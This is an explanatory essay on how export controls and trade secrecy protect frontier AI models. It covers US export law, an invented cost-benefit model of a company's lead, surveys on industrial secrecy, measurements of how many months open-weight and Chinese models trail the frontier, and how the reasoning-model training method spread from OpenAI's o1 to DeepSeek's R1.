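# Export controls and secrecy as protection for frontier AI models, and how quickly AI leads decay

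## What export controls and secrecy protect, and how a lead pays

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without the government's permission. Countries have long used them for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has also applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to train AI. Companies also protect their designs and methods by keeping them secret from competitors, and trade-secret law lets them sue people who take them.

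Export controls and secrecy both help preserve a lead in AI. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Others reach the same level later, at present usually within months. This delay is called the follower's lag or the leader's lead time, the period in which only the leader has the capability. Governments want to lengthen it for security and companies want to lengthen it for profit, but trying to do so has drawbacks for both.

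### Five things to protect

The assets behind a frontier model are its weights, the code, the know-how of the people who trained it, access to the running model, and the chips. Some of these are far easier to copy than others.

Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, stored as a file. Anyone with the file can run the model, given fairly simple software and enough chips. Training a model takes months of computing on a great many chips, but copying the weights takes only access to the machine that holds them and a connection fast enough to transfer them. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft for some time because the original is still there. The owner no longer has exclusive control of the model, and nobody can recall the copy. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* lists what a hostile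 state could do with the weights: run the model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competing system.

The code consists of the programs that prepare the data, run the training and serve the finished model. It is as easy to copy as the weights, and its files are much smaller, so an employee can carry them out more easily. On its own, the code is worth less than the weights, because a thief still needs data, chips and a long training run to produce a usable model.

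Know-how, which is harder to pin down, includes methods, data recipes, and experience. Some of it can be passed on in a sentence, without the source losing it. Merely hearing that a certain kind of training works can spare a follower many failed experiments. Other parts exist only as the judgement of people who have done the work, and move with them when they change employers. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observed that much of the know-how engineers need is too specialised to appear in any publication, and that the people most likely to have it are engineers at competing firms.

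Most customers of a frontier model only send requests over the internet to a computer the owner controls and receive answers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability crossing borders while the technology stays at home. The owner can meter, filter or quickly cut off access, which is impossible with a leaked file. However, sharing or reselling an account costs almost nothing. Each answer also briefly occupies chips, so one customer's use slows another's on a crowded service, although use does not deplete the capability itself. A competitor can also collect the answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation, which copies part of a model without a break-in.

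Chips are physical objects, so a buyer cannot use one chip in two data centres at once or make copies to replace the chips it loses. Stealing a chip's design does not help much either, because very few companies can build the factories needed to manufacture it. But a company can rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them from its own offices, without moving any hardware across a border.

Economists call a good "rival" when one party's use leaves less for others. Chips are rival, while files and ideas are not. If smugglers get a tenth of the chips, they get only a tenth of the computing power, so a leaky export control still blocks most of it. But someone who steals a model's weights once has the whole model and can copy it for anyone else.

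### What the law reaches

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Part 734* sets the scope of the regulations, which cover everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and certain things made abroad. Whether an exporter needs a licence for an item within that scope depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Items that are not on BIS's Commerce Control List fall into a residual class that exporters can mostly ship freely. BIS grants or refuses licence applications, and for some items and destinations it announces beforehand that it will presume a refusal.

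Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The definition includes source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but excludes object code, the translation that a machine runs. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain people with protected status. The rule matters a great deal to AI laboratories because, as Just Security notes, foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. A licence requirement on a technology can therefore stop a company from sharing it with some of its own engineers.

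American export controls can also apply to goods made abroad. A foreign product is covered if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few heavily restricted destinations. For some items, any controlled American content is enough. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extends control to foreign goods that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or that are made in a plant that is itself such a product. A chip made in an Asian factory can therefore need an American licence even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

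The export control system has two gaps that matter for AI. The first is that BIS does not regulate published information, the results of fundamental research or the contents of open patents, so controls can cover only what the owner has not released. A January 2025 rule on the weights of the most advanced models followed this principle. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule exempted published weights and did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code. The second gap concerns services. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS departed from that advice for advanced chips in a rule of 15 November 2026.

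Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Almost any business or technical information can qualify, from formulas to program code, whether or not it is written down. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a standard jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adds that facts an employee has memorised can qualify.

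Trade secret law protects only against "improper means", which include theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works, does not count as improper, and neither does arriving at the same idea independently. A patent holder can stop even a competitor who made the invention independently, but has to publish the invention, and the patent expires. A trade secret lasts until the information gets out.

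Trade secrets and export controls on information do not stop a follower from working out the same thing independently, which limits how much protection can be worth.

### What the extra months are worth

Imagine that nobody ever stole or leaked anything. Followers would still catch up through their own research after some number of months, *N*, which one may call the natural lead. A theft at month *t* ends the lead early. If the chance of such a theft is *p* without protection and *q* with it, then protection adds, on average,

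extra months = (*p* − *q*) × (*N* − *t*),

and its net worth is

extra months × value of a month − cost.

Protecting a model burdens a company in at least three ways. It has to pay for security, its research slows because colleagues can't talk freely, and it turns away some customers and loses others because of the checks.

The figures in this example are invented. A company earns an extra $50 million for each month in which it alone has the best model. Protection reduces the chance that someone copies the model at the end of month two from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. It costs the company $60 million for security, $50 million through slower research, and $10 million in lost customers for each month of the natural lead.

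| Invented example | Natural lead of 4 months | Natural lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra months, on average | 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 | 0.5 × (24 − 2) = 11 |
| Value at $50 million a month | $50 million | $550 million |
| Security | $60 million | $60 million |
| Slower research | $50 million | $50 million |
| Lost customers | $40 million | $240 million |
| Net result | loss of $100 million | gain of $200 million |

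The risk of theft and the protection against it are the same in both columns. When the natural lead is short, little is left to steal by the time a theft happens, and the company would do better to spend the money on its next model. On these figures, protection is worth its cost once the natural lead exceeds about eleven months.

This calculation is crude. It values every month equally, although the first months may be worth most if customers tend to stay with their first supplier. It also treats slower research as a fixed cost, when the real damage is delay. In the four-month case, protection yields one extra month on average, so security measures that delay the company's next model by a month cancel the whole gain. Finally, the calculation takes *N* as given, which is reasonable for securing the weights but wrong for some other measures. Keeping chips from a follower slows its research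 and so lengthens the natural lead. Secrecy about methods can do the same, since followers then have to work out what they could otherwise have read.

A government values a lead differently from a company. A company wants to keep its model from all competitors, wherever they are, and every month of sole possession brings in revenue. A government that imposes an export control usually has particular foreign states or criminals in mind, and may need them to lack a capability only until it has finished some task, such as repairing vulnerable software. In that case, the lead is valuable only if it lasts until the task is done. Suppose, to keep to the invented figures, that the task takes six months. If the natural lead is four months, protecting the weights cannot extend it to six. If the natural lead is 24 months, the same protection raises the chance of six clear months from 40 per cent to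 90. A state might pay far more for that than any company would, and under an export control the company bears much of the cost in lost sales, so the two can disagree about a control even if both have calculated correctly.

### How long secrets kept in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the best-known estimate of how fast technology leaks, using data on 100 American firms in older industries. Competitors generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of the product or process itself, including how it worked, generally leaked within about a year.

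Under the model, this result weakens the case for guarding AI secrets. If followers catch up in less than a year by their own efforts, preventing a leak that takes a year gains nothing. AI methods may well leak faster than industrial ones did in the 1980s, in which case secrecy has more to prevent. But even after a leak, a competitor who knows how a process works still has to get it working.

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a 1983 survey of 650 research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing business. The survey asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation and what it would cost. For a major new process without a patent, the median answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries. The median cost estimate was more than half, and up to all, of what the innovator had spent on research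 in 104 of 127 industries, and higher in another six. A competitor could duplicate a typical new product without a patent within a year in 85 of 129 industries. These figures apply to copying know-how and not to stealing model weights, because a thief who has the file skips nearly all of the work that made imitation slow and expensive for manufacturers.

Levin and colleagues also asked how well different means protect the advantage from an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Eleven years later Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked American industrial laboratories a similar question and received 1,478 replies. They dropped the smallest firms and, instead of using the scale, asked for what percentage of their innovations each means had been effective. The table shows the averages.

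| Means of protection | Processes, 1983 (1–7) | Products, 1983 (1–7) | Processes, 1994 (%) | Products, 1994 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23.3 | 34.8 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Learning faster from production | 5.02 | 5.09 | not asked | not asked |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 | 30.7 | 42.7 |
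| Manufacturing capability | not asked | not asked | 43.0 | 45.6 |

Patents rated poorly in both years, except in a few industries such as drugs. In 1983 managers rated lead time well above secrecy for both processes and products. They rated secrecy much higher for processes than for products, because a process stays inside the factory, while a firm has to show its product to customers, who may include competitors. When a company offers a frontier model as a service, the training is a process hidden from customers, while the answers are a product they can see.

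Secrecy is also weakest against independent research, which managers thought was the most effective way to learn about a competitor's technology. They scored it 4.76 for processes and 5.00 for products, compared with only about 4 for hiring away the innovator's researchers. A firm that kept all its researchers from joining competitors would therefore block one of the less effective routes.

Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries across the two surveys, using only large firms to keep the samples comparable. The number of industries in which secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products rose from none in 1983 to 24 in 1994. The researchers could not explain the increase. In semiconductors, the surveyed industry nearest to AI, laboratories found secrecy effective for 60 per cent of product innovations, lead time for 53 per cent and patents for 27 per cent. These percentages add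 up to well over 100 because firms use several means at once, often keeping an invention secret until launch and relying on their head start afterwards. They also count all innovations equally, so a means that protects one invention in ten may still protect the one that earns most of the money. Both surveys covered only manufacturers. A software company that can copy its product at no cost, and whose competitors can query that product over the internet, might have answered differently.

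One communications equipment maker told the 1994 interviewers that secrecy had the advantage of being cheap, but what is cheap for the firm may hold back others. Cohen and colleagues point out that secrecy lets less knowledge spill over to other firms than any other means of protection they studied, and economists count such spillovers among the main sources of productivity growth. Where each advance builds on earlier ones, strong protection of single achievements can slow the whole field, including in the protected firm's own country. Levin and colleagues give the example of the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s. They think its rapid progress might have been impossible if the law had strongly protected intellectual property.

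## How many months followers trail the best models

In the calculation above, protection was worthwhile only when the natural lead was long. Since 2025, several research groups and two governments have measured how long real leads last. Most compare closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai built most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so commentators often use the same figures to describe how far China trails the United States.

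Followers have trained models on answers from the leaders' models and may have picked up some of the leaders' secrets. The natural lead, which assumes no leaks, is therefore probably somewhat longer than the lags researchers observe.

### Counting the months

A follower's lag is the time between a leader first reaching a score and the follower matching it. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, covers too little to measure this lag, so the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Five models from its May 2026 table serve as an example.

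| Released | Model | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 150.00 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | closed | 153.45 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | closed | 157.73 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | open | 151.60 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | closed | 159.35 |

GPT-5 had scored just below Kimi K2.6, but Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score 153 days before Kimi's release, so the lag was about five months. On the day of its release, Kimi was 6.13 points behind the best model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap in points by a quarter, to 7.75, while the lag grew by only three days.

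A follower's gap in points and its gap in months can move in opposite directions, because the best models do not improve at a steady rate. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. If the frontier rises by 6 points a year, a follower that trails by 5 points is ten months behind. If the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year and the gap widens to 7 points, the follower is only six months behind.

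Some reports measure the gap in percentage points on benchmarks instead of months. Mozilla put closed models' average lead over open models at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, close to zero in February 2025 and 3.3 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Converting those figures to months requires knowing how fast scores were rising at the time.

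Index scores are estimates, so the measured lag also depends on how close a follower's score must be to count as caught up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from randomly redrawn benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the redraws. A model can therefore pass while probably still being slightly worse. Under this rule, the average lag in early 2026 was four months. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average is six months. The six-month figure fits better with the average gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

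The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. Every day without a better open model adds a day to the lag, and a strong release cuts it by weeks or months at once. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which includes both highs and lows. Anyone who measures it on the day of a big release, when interest is greatest, will find it near its lowest point.

### What the measurements found

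In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and by an average of 7 points in score. At times there was no gap. Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The four-month figure from May 2026 is slightly higher than the earlier average but well within its uncertainty, and Epoch had changed its averaging method in between.

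Epoch AI found a longer lag for Chinese models than for open-weight models, averaging seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranging from 4 to 14. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed for 14 months. Every frontier model throughout this period was American. Part of the difference from the open-weight figure comes from the counting rule, since Epoch counted a Chinese model as having caught up only if it scored no more than one point below the model it was following. Some of the rest comes from Meta's Llama models, which shortened the open-weight lag in 2024 but are not Chinese.

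The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, level with GPT-5. Its method comes from school testing. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and plots the abilities against release dates. On the resulting scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were more than ten times as good.

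Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, released on 16 June, with older American ones. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

Britain's AI Security Institute found similar lags in cybersecurity in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short, specific tasks and by almost seven on long simulated attacks. Three months later, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers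 find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, based on the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete.

Estimates for other abilities fall in the same range. METR, a research nonprofit, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data in September 2026 and got a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In the same month, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

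The newest figures date from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

### Why the answers differ

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and Epoch's estimate of four months both date from May 2026. The lenient counting rule explains some of the difference, and the choice of tests explains much of the rest. CAISI's results for three models show how much the choice of tests matters.

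| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
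| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics test, but all three models scored above 90 per cent, so that test cannot measure the gap between them. On each of the last three tests, GPT-5.5 failed at least a fifth of the tasks and still led DeepSeek V4 Pro by at least 33 points. An average over mostly easy tests will therefore make a follower look closer to the best models than an average over hard tests will.

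Developers can also tune a model to tests whose questions are public, by training it on similar tasks or by letting the questions slip into the training data. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. It was eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks, which CAISI had chosen before seeing any results and which included PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2 are not public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own technical paper as putting V4 three to six months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no developer had seen.

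A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The most likely explanation is that open models are tuned to the public tests, but two problems with private tests would also make the lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer run its model on another company's servers, and a badly configured server can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to part of one of the private tests, which may have helped its models pass some thresholds sooner. The true lag in general ability may therefore be somewhat below eight to ten months.

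Every one of these measurements uses release dates, although a company can use a model itself, and has mastered the methods behind it, as soon as training ends. The two lags are related as follows:

lag in training = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay,

where each delay is the time from the end of training to release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out. For Anthropic's Mythos they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, which puts the public release of the related model Fable 114 days later. If a follower released its model 30 days after training, an invented figure, a measured lag of four months would really be almost seven.

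Some models stay inside the company for much longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it did not plan to release for months. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, give two reasons for such delays. Companies need time for safety testing, and a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. They expect the second reason to grow stronger as models improve. Epoch AI can only score models that enough people have tested, and it says its four-month estimate may be too low partly because it leaves out unreleased models.

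The right measure of the lag depends on its purpose. A government worried about criminals downloading a model should compare release dates, since criminals can only use models that have been released. If it wants to know how far a rival state's laboratories trail American ones in research, training dates are a better guide, and the public figures probably understate the gap.

### Is the lag shrinking?

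When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the US had lost a lead that its policymakers had believed to be six to 12 months. Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which is building the parts of websites and programs that users see. But in cybersecurity tests by two governments, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

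Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make a more careful case that the lag is shrinking. They split the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, arguing that every benchmark stops being useful once models master it. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 began the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

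Three eras are little evidence for such a strong conclusion, which also depends on which model marks the start of the last era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the authors' tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third. A follower that matches the first model of an era is also still behind the frontier, because the best models have improved in the meantime. During the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the era before. The authors still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

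Since methods differ so much, the best evidence on the trend comes from groups that have measured twice.

| Measured by | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | 3.5 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues, tests chosen for each era | 8.5 months (to May 2025) | 4.8 or 6 months (to April or June 2026) |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (models of January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models of April and June 2026) |
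| CAISI, five or four fields | 8 months (model of April 2026) | 6 months (model of June 2026) |

Three of the four lags fell. CAISI's two figures don't establish a trend, because they are for models that different companies released less than two months apart. CAISI also dropped abstract reasoning, a weak field for DeepSeek, from the second figure. The decline AISI measured is better evidence, because its 2025 and 2026 tests were similar. But it covers only cybersecurity, and Epoch's later figure for that field is at the top of AISI's range.

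The comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several tests 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. It found that the gap has since grown on both public and private tests. The gap Mozilla measured in percentage points followed the same pattern. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks the gap may be widening.

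Mozilla's task-length data gives the most dramatic forecast. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Starting from a lag of 4.4 months, open models would catch up about 11 months after September 2026 and then pull ahead. The forecast deserves little weight because it is based on so few models. Tom's Hardware also notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.

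Most of the decline in the lag seems to have happened before 2025. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, while DeepSeek took about four to match o1-preview. Since then, most estimates have been between three and eight months, with up to ten on private tests, and they vary more by method than by year. Cybersecurity may be an exception. Raschka's estimate of 93 days is at the low end, but it applies to the best open model at the time.

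None of these figures can predict how long a current lead will last. Researchers can measure a lead only after a follower catches up, so the longest leads are the last to be counted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not tell from its estimate of four to seven months whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

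A constant lag in months can still mean a growing difference in ability. A four-month lag equaled 2 index points when the frontier rose 6 points a year, and equals almost 5 now that it rises 14. Zvi says Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, "but the months are denser now". The number of months matters most to a government that needs time to repair software, while the difference in ability may matter more to a company selling the better model, because customers pay for what a model can do.

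A leading company has competitors closer behind it than the makers of open models. GPT-4 was the top model on Epoch's index for about a year. Since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus replaced it, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In the invented example, the thief copied the model at the end of month two, by which time a typical leader would already have lost first place to a competitor that had stolen nothing. An overall ranking is a poor measure of particular strengths, and a company can keep a valuable lead in coding, for example, after losing first place. But securing the weights protects a lead for less time for a company whose main competitors are other American laboratories than for a government concerned with China.

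### When frontier performance reaches ordinary hardware

Kimi K3 is free to download, but companies and states can afford the hardware to run it while few individuals can. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up that Mozilla lists for running it has 64 or more AI chips. Smaller open models lag further behind. On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top in September 2026, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware. The best open model of any size was only about three points behind the closed leader.

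Frontier capabilities still reach small machines before long, because developers keep getting the same performance from smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That interval may have changed since the very large open models of 2026 appeared. If it still holds, a capability that only one laboratory has today will be available to well-equipped organisations in about half a year and to hobbyists in about a year. Limits on chips can delay some of those organisations but do little to delay hobbyists, who can run the models on gaming cards they already own.

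## Secret training methods: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and trade-secret law

A lag of four to eight months reflects everything a follower lacks, including chips, data, staff and methods. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, comes closer to showing how long a training method alone can stay secret. OpenAI kept the method in-house for most of a year, but others had it within months of the model's release.

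### From Q* to R1

The method applies reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to long written reasoning. The developer picks problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics, so nobody has to grade the individual steps. The model writes out its reasoning in many attempts at each problem. Training then makes it more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that ended in a correct answer and less likely to produce other kinds. As training goes on, the reasoning grows longer, and the model more often checks its work and abandons approaches that fail.

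DeepSeek published its own version of the central calculation, called GRPO, in February 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then strengthens or weakens that attempt in proportion to

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. So a developer who knows the formula still needs a large supply of problems of the right difficulty.

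OpenAI had at least an early form of the method by November 2023, when news reports mentioned an internal project called Q*. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, counts ten months of secrecy from then until o1's release. The general idea was less secret than the working method. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew its method.

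When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it tried to sell the model while keeping the training method secret. Customers saw the answers and a summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself, which OpenAI said it hid partly for competitive advantage. Competitors did learn from the announcement that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning, and that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to think. They could also see from the scores that the approach worked, which may have been the most useful information. Outsiders still had to guess whether OpenAI graded each step or had the model search through many partial solutions.

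DeepSeek settled much of this in January 2025 by publishing R1's weights and a paper on how it was trained. The researchers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with automatic checks and no human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's success rate on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The paper also describes the further steps that made R1 pleasant to use, beginning with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It reports that grading each step and searching through partial solutions did not work, which could spare readers the expense of trying them. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, but other developers could follow the published method whether or not that is true.

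| Date | Event | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | News reports mention Q* | −10 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek shows a preview of R1 | 2.3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its method | 4.3 |
| May 2025 | An updated R1 overtakes o1-preview on Cloutier and colleagues' tests | 8.5 |

At least 14 months passed between OpenAI's first work on the method and DeepSeek's paper. For ten of those months, OpenAI had no product based on the method, and so no revenue from customers using it.

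An earlier secret lasted a little longer after its owner revealed the results. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, and at first the company described the method only in outline. A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing the system within seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. However, followers worked out the secret in both examples, and nobody can list the methods that are still secret for comparison.

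### How know-how gets out

When several companies have independently found the same method, any one of them can end the secret for all by publishing it. For instance, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Developers use these laws to decide how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data.

A product can also reveal how it was made. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the concept of a reasoning model as an example of something outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible sign in the finished model.

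Some of the most valuable ideas are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Experts RAND consulted thought the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Buck says researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him things that seem to be important commercial secrets, and he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another.

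Researchers also move in both directions between frontier companies and smaller ones. The frontier companies pay more. Epoch estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Thieves can take what nobody could memorise, such as a whole code base. RAND lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain know-how, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, seduction and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal something by accident.

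With so many leaks, insiders know less that others don't than one might expect. Buck asked himself how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as the private information he would get from a job at a frontier company. He settled on 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the company staff he asked. To reach his figure he considered three kinds of knowledge:

- Insiders know much more about how companies train models to be safe and how they handle problems. Buck thought this mattered most.
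- They learn about new models earlier, but companies now release most models soon after finishing them.
- They know of unpublished algorithms, which Buck ranked last, partly because open models trail the closed ones by so little.

This is one person's guess about information that helps make AI safe. Buck ranks algorithms last, but a competitor would value them far more highly. Buck is also unusually well connected, so an ordinary outsider is further behind.

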